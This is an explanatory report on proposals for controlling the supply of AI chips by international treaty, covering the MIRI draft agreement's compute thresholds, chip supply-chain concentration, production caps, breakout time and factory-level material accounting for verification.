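# Controlling the supply of AI chips by international agreement: verification, consolidation and what they cost

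## AI chips, the factories that make them, and the idea of controlling them by treaty

International control of AI chips would mean that states agree to monitor, and perhaps restrict, the supply of the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Current proposals would have inspectors track chips from the factory, let governments cap yearly output, and require anyone who owns a large group of chips to keep it at a site open to inspection. No such treaty is in force. So far there are a few drafts, technical research on how to verify compliance, and national export controls.

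The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt work on AI far more capable than people at every mental task, because they think such AI could lead to human extinction. They also write that the political will for the agreement is missing. Whether the agreement would work is a separate question from whether the danger is real, and it depends a good deal on how chips are made.

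### What counts as an AI chip, and how to measure one

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers. Running the model, or inference, is the computation done each time someone uses it. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so an AI chip has circuits built for that job and a lot of very fast memory. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example, and Google's counterpart is the TPU. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they base their rules on how much computing a group of chips can do together.

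A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. The number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of hardware. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate how long sixteen H100s would take to perform 10^22 FLOP, the size at which a training run would come under monitoring in their draft. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which makes them about twice as fast, but do useful work only half the time, so the two adjustments cancel. The sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and finish in 7.3 days. A run a hundred times larger would take them two years.

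The H100-equivalent puts different chips on one scale. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This example comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed. The two methods usually give similar ratios between chips, but a treaty would have to pick one. Both rely on chips' specifications, which can differ from their performance in real work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

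### From design to data centre

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total for five large designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and China's Huawei with 132,000. These figures are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell.

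Nvidia designs chips but owns no factory to make them. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts the wafer into dies. A logic die is the part of an AI chip that does the computing. Its finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, points out that only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines.

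Taiwan's TSMC is the dominant foundry. It held a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all foundry work, including cheap chips made on old processes, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts TSMC's share of leading-edge manufacturing capacity at almost 90 per cent. According to MIRI, most AI chips in 2025 were made using versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. Newer chips are moving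 to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and the company dominates 3-nanometre capacity too, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

These plants also make chips for uses other than AI. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest, so an inspector at a logic fab would have seen mostly non-AI chips. AI's share is growing fast, however. IFP cites a forecast by the analysts SemiAnalysis that AI would take roughly 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

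The memory comes from other suppliers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies that can feed data to the processor very quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung's share had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and it may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on South Korean export statistics, of $8.7 billion in third-quarter HBM sales for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The ranking hardly matters to an inspectorate as long as the same few companies make nearly all HBM.

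Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which makes the connections between them short and dense. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four American designers' share of CoWoS output at 80 to 85 per cent after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025. Epoch AI's other estimate, by value and for the whole year, is above 90 per cent. Manufacturers produce HBM and advanced packaging almost exclusively for AI, so both indicate AI chip production much more reliably than logic wafers do.

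All three inputs were short in 2026. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what the company could supply, and all three HBM makers had sold their 2026 output in advance. IFP concludes that the scarcest input sets the number of finished chips, since spare wafers are no use without the capacity to package them. By the same logic, a treaty that limited only HBM or only packaging would still limit the supply of AI chips.

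After packaging, the chips are tested and assembled into servers. A common H100 server holds eight chips, and Nvidia's later NVL72 system puts 72 in one rack. The servers then go to a data centre, where technicians connect them to power, cooling and a fast network. The argument that the supply chain is narrow rests on the earlier steps, from the EUV machine to the packaging line. Scher and colleagues would still have inspectors track each chip until it is installed, because chips can go missing after packaging.

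China is building its own supply chain, in which Huawei is the leading chip designer, SMIC is the main foundry and CXMT makes memory. CXMT had 10 per cent of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 per cent a year before, but it does not appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM table. How much the chain can produce is uncertain. IFP estimated that a million imported H200s, the H100's successor, would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026, which implies domestic output equivalent to about 250,000 H200s. That is hard to reconcile with the 132,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei shipped in a single quarter of 2025. Stocks of foreign parts may explain some of the difference. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, when American controls were about to end that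 trade. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing abroad. The total is under a tenth of the world stock, but it is large enough that an agreement would have to account for it.

### Why the proposals start with hardware

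Training a leading AI model takes data, skilled people, algorithms and thousands of chips. The chips are by far the easiest of these to keep track of. They are expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and in early 2026 a single H200 sold online in the United States for $30,000 to $34,000. They are also physical objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can check them against an owner's list. Current AI chips are recognisable by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, so they should not be hard to tell from phone chips made in the same plant.

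Software has none of these properties. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can make another at almost no cost. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had put the files for many of them on the internet. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now stop people from using those.

Knowledge is the harder problem because it weakens the controls on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 2,700 chips today. At that rate it would take 100 in three years, and an agreement written around large data centres would no longer cover it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some AI research as well, a step they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. Koopmanschap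 and Barten's analysis, which covers only technical feasibility, suggests that controls at the factories would hold up best. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, tracking new chips out of a few known factories stays workable, while finding hidden ones becomes intractable.

### Monitoring, limiting and gathering

"Controlling chips" can mean quite different things. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight detailed proposals. Six would track chip production, two would cap it, and only one, the MIRI draft, would gather chips into monitored facilities.

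Monitoring production means tracking each new chip from the wafer to the data centre, without limiting how many chips a company makes. Under the MIRI draft, sales between member states would normally go ahead and be recorded, but a factory where tracking was not feasible would have to stop making AI chips until tracking became feasible.

A production cap limits the number of AI chips made in a year. It is meant to lengthen breakout time, the time that a state abandoning the agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. A country with idle factories and a large stock of chips could move quickly. Scher and colleagues leave the cap optional and would set it high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. The treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, which share much of their wording with the MIRI draft, discuss banning all new AI chips if monitoring proved infeasible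 or smuggling could not be stopped. Such a ban would forgo any income the chips could have earned in harmless uses, and inspectors would still have to visit the factories to confirm that they were not making AI chips.

Gathering deals with chips that have already left the factory, including the millions sold before any agreement existed. The five designers in Voronoi's count shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in one quarter, so new production could soon far exceed that old stock. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips would still matter, because the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their draft would require owners to keep any group above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, a site that the state has reported to the other parties and opened to their inspectors.

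The literature calls this consolidation. The term refers here only to where chips are kept, though in business it usually means that companies merge. The MIRI draft would not require TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron to merge, pool their plants or hand them to a government. Large data centres would stay where they are, under their present private owners, with inspectors inside. The owner of a smaller group of chips might have to move them to a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation would therefore directly burden chip owners, and would affect fabricators mainly by restricting where their products may go. Monitoring and caps, by contrast, would apply inside the factories themselves.

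## Deciding what the agreement covers and forbids

The agreement's drafters must decide which groups of chips it covers, what factories may keep making, and which research could undermine the other restrictions. The MIRI draft covers these in Article V (gathering chips), Article VI (production and trade) and Article VIII (research). All three support Article IV, which limits the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them, but give reasons for most of the numbers.

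### The terms of the MIRI draft

Article IV would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement began would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Nobody can stop people from using the ones that are already public, so Scher and colleagues aim only to prevent large modifications. Developers would have to count either the operations they perform or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to a smaller number format would not reduce the total.

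Article V, the rule on declared facilities, applies to any "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one group if they sit in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be just within the limit, and a third would put the owner over it. A single NVL72 rack is far above it. A state with too many declared facilities for inspectors to handle would have to merge some of them. Smaller groups could stay where they are, as long as nobody linked them or moved them to avoid monitoring. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until officials certified their destruction.

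Article VI requires factories to be monitored, halts those that inspectors cannot monitor, and sets trade rules that depend on the goods and the buyer. Member states could normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, which at first would consist of the United States and China. If the Netherlands and Taiwan both came under the agreement, ASML would need American and Chinese consent to ship a lithography machine to TSMC. The rule for equipment is stricter because a factory can produce chips for many years, whereas a chip is useful for only a few, so a state might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave. States outside the agreement could expect to be refused both chips and equipment. Members would need authorisation to sell them even ordinary chips made on a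 28-nanometre process or better.

Article VIII restricts research that would make the other limits easier to evade. It covers better general-purpose training methods, ways of spreading a training run over scattered chips, faster or more efficient AI chips, and new ways of making them. Officials would class each line of work as banned or as controlled, which means allowed under supervision. No member could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would be unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. Hardware research is restricted because it could make inspectors' work harder. A hidden data centre with more efficient chips would draw less power for the same work, and a simpler manufacturing process might let someone make chips outside the few factories that inspectors know about.

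### The arithmetic behind sixteen H100s

The size of the unmonitored group follows from how long it would take to do something that the agreement forbids. That time is the size of the training run divided by the number of chips, their speed and the share of the time they spend on useful work. With 8-bit numbers an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If, as before, it does useful work half the time, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, sixteen chips manage

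16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Their owner could thus pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training runs are banned. Further training of existing models is capped at 10^23 FLOP, which would take 73 days. All these times double with 16-bit numbers at the same rate of use.

The two-year estimate is for sixteen chips working alone. Ten such groups, together holding about $5 million of chips at 2025 prices, could finish a banned run in 73 days if they cooperated efficiently over the internet. The draft would treat them as one cluster, because chips that share a job count together however slow the link, but an inspector would first have to discover that they were cooperating. This kind of training is getting easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues,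 2025) cites work from Google DeepMind that spread large-scale training over slow links and got similar results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

Price also influenced the choice of sixteen. Few private individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. But MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares sixteen H100s to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, which suggests that some academic groups would have to move their machines into a declared facility. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to police, yet Scher and colleagues think it might have to come down to eight. In a post on the thresholds, MIRI concedes that even sixteen "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but hopes that someone would notice a training run that lasted two years.

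### How the other proposals set their limits

Three other proposals contain numerical limits, all of them looser. Koopmanschap and Barten list Al Ramiah and colleagues as proposing a strict training limit of 10^25 FLOP. The proposal itself, published in 2025, gives that figure as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, not as a ban. Koopmanschap is an author of both works, so the stricter reading may reflect what the group had in mind.

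According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP and licensing from 10^25 FLOP. Hardware would need a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, and nobody could run a system faster than 10^19 FLOP/s.

The fourth set of limits comes from *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's long essay *Keep the Future Human*. It also proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but counts all the computation behind a model's output, including the computation done when someone uses the model. A second ceiling, 10^20 FLOP/s, would limit how fast a model may run. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Because the 10^18 FLOP/s threshold is for reporting models, it only roughly corresponds to a rule about how many chips someone may own.

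At the H100's 16-bit speed, 10^17 FLOP/s is about 100 H100s and 10^18 FLOP/s is about 1,000. With 8-bit numbers, half as many chips would provide the same speed. The last column of the table shows how long the largest group of chips below each proposal's hardware line would need for a banned run. It repeats the MIRI calculation for each proposal, assuming 8-bit numbers and chips that do useful work half the time.

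| Proposal | Ban starts at | Oversight of training starts at | Oversight of hardware starts at | Time to reach a banned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (example) | none given | none given | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 320 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 32 years |

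The MIRI draft has the strictest limits, but it also has the smallest gap between the chips it leaves unmonitored and the training it bans. Someone who secretly combined ten groups of the permitted size could complete a banned training run in 73 days under the MIRI draft, compared with about three years under Aguirre's limits. The 73-day run would be a thousand times smaller than the one Aguirre wants to ban, and presumably less dangerous. Still, if a negotiator raised only MIRI's hardware limit, say to 100 H100s to spare the universities, a single group of the permitted size could complete a banned run in about four months instead of two years.

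The proposed limits of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP differ mostly because their purposes differ. Scher and colleagues want to hold AI below the level of the best models of 2025, while Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre accepts that a limit on computation would probably not stop less extreme but very disruptive systems unless it were quite low. For those systems, the essay relies on licensing and strict legal liability for developers, which make a tight cap less necessary.

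### Why the limits would have to fall

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit allows increasingly capable models. The rate of improvement is disputed. The MIRI draft uses a factor of three a year, based on data that end in 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 by comparing two families of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more.

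The highest estimate comes from MIRI itself, a month after it published the draft. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the computation later developers needed to match a given score on a set of tests fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the results. The post gives a forecast of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The wide interval shows how little anyone knows about this number, and progress in matching old models may differ from progress towards new abilities. To go on catching the same abilities, the sixteen-chip limit would have to shrink to a single H100 in about two and a half years at a factor of three a year, in fourteen months at a factor of ten, and in eleven months at a factor of twenty.

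The main argument for Article VIII is that if its research ban worked, the rates above would no longer apply and the limits could stay roughly where they are. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another jump of that size could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

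A research ban would not undo progress made before it began. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after it proposed the thresholds. If training became three times more efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. If it became twenty times more efficient each year, the same run would match 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold for a "frontier" model in California's law. Negotiators who adopted the 2025 thresholds unchanged could therefore be signing a much looser agreement than Scher and colleagues intended.

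Someone has to be able to change the agreement's thresholds quickly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change them at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than the previous best. This would give the parties a concrete measure to debate, but Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that the tests are still too imprecise to use without a large safety margin.

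### Monitor production, cap it or ban it

The rules on production matter most if the agreement breaks down. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to build a superintelligence, so nobody can calculate breakout time. But one can calculate how long a state would need for a training run of a given size with the chips it already has, and that time is short. If Chinese companies could pool their estimated 1.16 million H100-equivalents, the chips would perform 10^27 FLOP in about ten days, under the same assumptions as before. The chips are spread over many sites and could not work together that efficiently, but the run would still be short even if it took several months longer.

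Under monitoring, chip factories keep producing, the world keeps the benefits, and safety depends on other states noticing a breakout and acting in time. To reduce this risk, the draft agreement requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must give up or disable its covered clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government bent on a breakout might refuse. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

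A production cap would at least keep the problem from growing. At the rate five large designers were shipping chips in late 2025, the world's stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents would double in ten months, and so would the computing power available for a breakout. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly argue that caps would slow the growth of computing power and give regulators time to put other controls in place. Governments would divide an agreed total among their manufacturers and license production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate demand. The quotas could rise or fall with the assessed risk.

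The MIRI draft gives no figure for the cap beyond its aim of allowing replacement and modest growth. If we assume for illustration that a chip lasts five years, replacing a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would take 3 million a year, about a sixth of the rate at which the five designers were shipping at the end of 2025. A cap that allows replacement and modest growth could therefore cut production drastically, and the world would lose whatever the missing chips could have done in permitted uses.

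A production cap would leave existing chips alone, so it would hardly lengthen breakout time in its first years. It would also leave idle production lines ready to restart, although its stated purpose in the draft is to prevent excess capacity. Article VI refers to limits on the production of "AI chips", and a cap on the number of chips would encourage designers to put more computing power into each one. Counting H100-equivalents would close that loophole, and so would the limits on chip design in Article VIII, if they held.

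A ban on producing new AI chips would go further. If owners kept their existing chips, a breakout would remain possible until those chips wore out. If the parties also scrapped existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That is by far the longest delay of any option, and it would give other states plenty of time to see new factories being built. Scrapping the chips would also end nearly all the benefits of present AI, including the use of existing models, which the draft is meant to preserve. Scher and colleagues decide against this approach because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, but they keep a production ban in reserve in case that proves wrong.

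Judged on breakout time alone, the cap is closer to monitoring than to a ban. Its value would build up over years, as the stock of chips stopped growing instead of doubling repeatedly. That is a serious argument for a cap in an agreement meant to last decades, but the lost output is harder to justify if the aim is to gain two or three years.

Parties could also lengthen breakout time without reducing the number of chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several governments renew a licence, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. The draft requires none of these, and the first two would need secure hardware that does not yet exist.

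### Too strict or too lax

The draft would ban training from 10^24 FLOP, far below the thresholds in existing law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. These laws impose duties on developers but do not ban training. The draft's threshold would outlaw a new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training at the threshold costs only around a million dollars. One reader of MIRI's post warned that officials would see such a ban as outside the range of acceptable policy.

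MIRI answers that it chose the numbers for safety. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, and MIRI argues that governments should therefore slow down, as a driver in fog would brake if they knew there was a cliff somewhere ahead. Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes control harder. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control every use of it as well as training, and by then more chips will have spread to more places. This is a good argument for having some margin, but it does little to show how large the margin should be, and MIRI concedes that too low a threshold would waste a great deal of value.

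Others may object to the powers governments would gain. Under the draft, officials would gather computing power in known places, monitor training and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but consider the alternative worse. Without an agreement, they argue, a company might build a controllable superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely. Scher and colleagues also propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

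Another reader of MIRI's post made the opposite complaint, that sixteen chips may be too many. The reader thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough for a superintelligence, and a single H100 could perform that much computation in 27 hours. The reader argued that no inspectorate could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should avoid depending on one. The draft's hardware controls would not prevent this case, so the agreement would have to rely on the research ban. MIRI acknowledges that the whole scheme assumes nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms that exist when the agreement begins.

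A related criticism is that the draft lets chips continue to exist at all, which keeps breakout time short. Scher and colleagues reply that they sought a balance between safety and what governments might accept, and admit they may not have found the best one. They are optimistic that good verification, backed by a willingness to act, would be enough.

Scher and colleagues' position is weakest where it depends on the state of AI in 2025. Their draft mainly limits the training of new models, because in August 2025 it did not seem that running existing models could contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgement looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. They foresaw that if existing models could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would also have to check what chips are doing when they run old models, which is much harder than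 spotting a new training run. Where such checks were not good enough, Article VII of the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off.

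## Monitoring production from wafer to installed server

Every limit in the MIRI draft depends on knowing how many AI chips exist and where they are. Inspectors would have to search for chips already sold, but new chips should be easier to track because counting can start at the factory. Scher and colleagues list the stages to monitor under Article VI but leave the methods to an unwritten annex. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also leaves the details of tracking production to future work. Still, the proposals describe enough separate checks to piece together a procedure, and routine chipmaking practices fill most of the gaps.

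### Counting at each stage

Inspectors at a logic fab would first want to know what it can make. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest checking for EUV machines, whose presence shows that a site can make the latest chips, and using the floor area or the number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output. The EUV test would work less well in China, where SMIC has made AI chips for Huawei without EUV machines. The output estimate is also only a rough check, because fabs rarely run at exactly full capacity. A gap of a few per cent between maximum and declared output would not prove that a fab was hiding chips.

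Inspectors would therefore also have to count the blank wafers a fab receives and the wafers it starts, scraps and finishes. Fabs already number their wafers and log each machine a wafer passes through so that engineers can trace defects. Inspectors could compare these logs with the fab's purchases of wafers and chemicals. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests fitting monitoring instruments to the chipmaking machines or their power systems, which would give inspectors a source besides the fab's own figures. Each chip design has its own set of masks, the patterned plates from which a lithography machine prints the design, so inspectors could tell AI wafers from others by logging which masks the fab uses.

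An HBM plant is simpler to monitor because almost all its output is for AI. Inspectors would count the stacks by type, including the failed ones, and match each shipment with the packaging plant's receipts.

Logic dies and HBM stacks come together at the packaging plant, and each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of each. If a plant receives parts for 10,000 chips, it should be able to show finished chips, failed chips and unused sets of parts that add up to 10,000. A mismatch would be harder to explain away at this stage than at the logic fab, because packaging starts with parts that have already passed a test.

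On the test floor, machines run electrical tests on each packaged chip and store the results, and the manufacturer sorts the chips into grades. Inspectors would compare the number of chips tested with the numbers shipped, scrapped and in stock. This is also a good stage to give each chip an identity. An ordinary serial number is not enough, since a state could copy a registered chip's number onto an unregistered one. Scher and Thiergart want something harder to fake, such as a secret key inside the chip or a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between pieces of silicon. They estimate that this would take one to three years. Many AI chips already have a feature like this, but it is unclear how well it would withstand a determined government.

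The server assembler would then record which chips go into which server, and the chain of custody would continue during transport. Under the MIRI draft, a state would announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. The five large designers sold about 50,000 H100-equivalents a day in late 2025, so each approval would have to cover a whole shipment. Baker would add cameras and GPS devices to the vehicles, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that several countries could follow shipments with drones. At the data centre, inspectors would read the chips' identities, check them against the assembler's list and enter them in the state's register, which the state would have to update at least every 90 days.

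### Where the proposals differ

Baker gives the most detail on fabs. A state could report its machines honestly but understate their output, run undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build a fab in secret, and Baker lists several checks against each. The instruments, purchase records and guards at the gate are checks against understated output. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines by searching the building and comparing it with its plans to find hidden rooms. Baker presents all this as a demonstration that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips, not as a policy recommendation.

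Baker counts at least five layers of defence that a serious attempt to collect chips in secret would have to get past. If each layer had only an even chance of catching the attempt, and the layers worked independently, it would fail 97 per cent of the time. But their independence is doubtful, because a government that controls a fab, its suppliers' paperwork and the guards on the road could defeat several layers with one decision. Where the layers depend largely on that government's cooperation, they are less likely to catch the attempt than this calculation implies.

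Scher and Thiergart propose a similar mix of inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and estimate that it could be in place in less than a year. They made estimates of this kind quickly and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this would make it easy to get thousands of people to do the work. The estimate is more useful as a claim that the monitoring requires no new technology than as a forecast of how long it would take to set up.

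Wasil and colleagues are at least as interested in what the chips contain as in how many are made. If the parties had agreed to build only chips with certain control features, inspectors would check samples for those features, including some taken midway through production, because an audit of quantities would miss a chip that someone had secretly altered.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses verification on chips rather than factories. A verifier would check the locations and owners of random samples of chips at any time between manufacture and destruction. For hardware whose design has to be trusted, specialists could strip samples layer by layer and compare the circuits with the disclosed design. The proposal also relies on the number of people involved in changing a chip's design. One interviewee, who had worked in hardware manufacturing,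 said that changing an existing chip's masks normally needs several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail, so many employees would know of it and any of them might talk.

This approach needs fewer inspectors inside fabs, and it could work even if violators spread their chips over many small sites. But inspectors can only sample chips from a list, and the list is only as accurate as the factory's count. A chip that was never given an identity has no chain of custody to check. Any serious version of the scheme therefore depends on the fab's own records, especially its scrap figures.

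### A worked account

Material accounting means checking that what enters a factory matches what leaves it, is scrapped or stays in stock. For a logic fab the balance is

dies printed = dies shipped + dies scrapped + change in stock + dies unaccounted for.

Scrap is difficult to account for. Some dies on every wafer have defects, and the share that work, called the yield, varies with the design and improves as engineers learn the process. An outsider therefore does not know what yield to expect.

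Suppose, for illustration, that a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 candidate dies, which is roughly how many fit on a standard wafer if a die measures eight square centimetres. The true yield is 71 per cent, but the fab declares 70. Suppose also that each finished chip takes one logic die and six HBM stacks.

| Monthly figures, assumed for illustration | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
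| Candidate dies | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Working dies | 420,000 | 426,000 |
| Scrapped dies | 180,000 | 174,000 |
| HBM stacks needed for the working dies | 2,520,000 | 2,556,000 |

The declared account balances despite an error of one point in one month's yield, because it counts 6,000 working dies as scrap. If each die became a chip like the H100, they would make 375 groups of 16, the largest size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. All 6,000 chips in one place could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days, under the same assumptions as before.

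Test records narrow the gap because a cheating factory would have to falsify the results for individual dies. Before cutting a wafer, the factory tests every die and records the result by position. Inspectors could copy these records directly from the test machines, then ask for particular rejected dies and retest them. In the example, one in thirty of the declared rejects is actually a working die. If inspectors chose 89 rejects at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of these false rejects, which would either pass the retest or be missing. The factory would have to keep its scrap until inspectors had finished this check.

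A die that fails retesting for one product may still be usable in another, because chip companies often sell partly defective dies as lower-grade products with the faulty parts switched off. Inspectors would need to know how much of each die works, and the account should treat a usable reject as stock until someone destroys it.

Counting HBM stacks provides a check from outside the fab. Turning the hidden dies into working chips would require another 36,000 stacks, an increase of 1.4 per cent over what the declared output requires. If inspectors could account for all but half a per cent of the stacks, at most 12,600 could be missing, enough for 2,100 chips. That is about a third of the original gap, though still enough for 131 groups of 16. The memory usually comes from a different company, often in another country, so a cheating fab would also need a partner or an old stockpile.

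Stockpiles are the main weakness of this check. By the earlier estimate, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, enough to supply the hidden dies in this example for about 16 years. Inspectors would have to count the stacks already in warehouses before they could learn much about new chips from the account.

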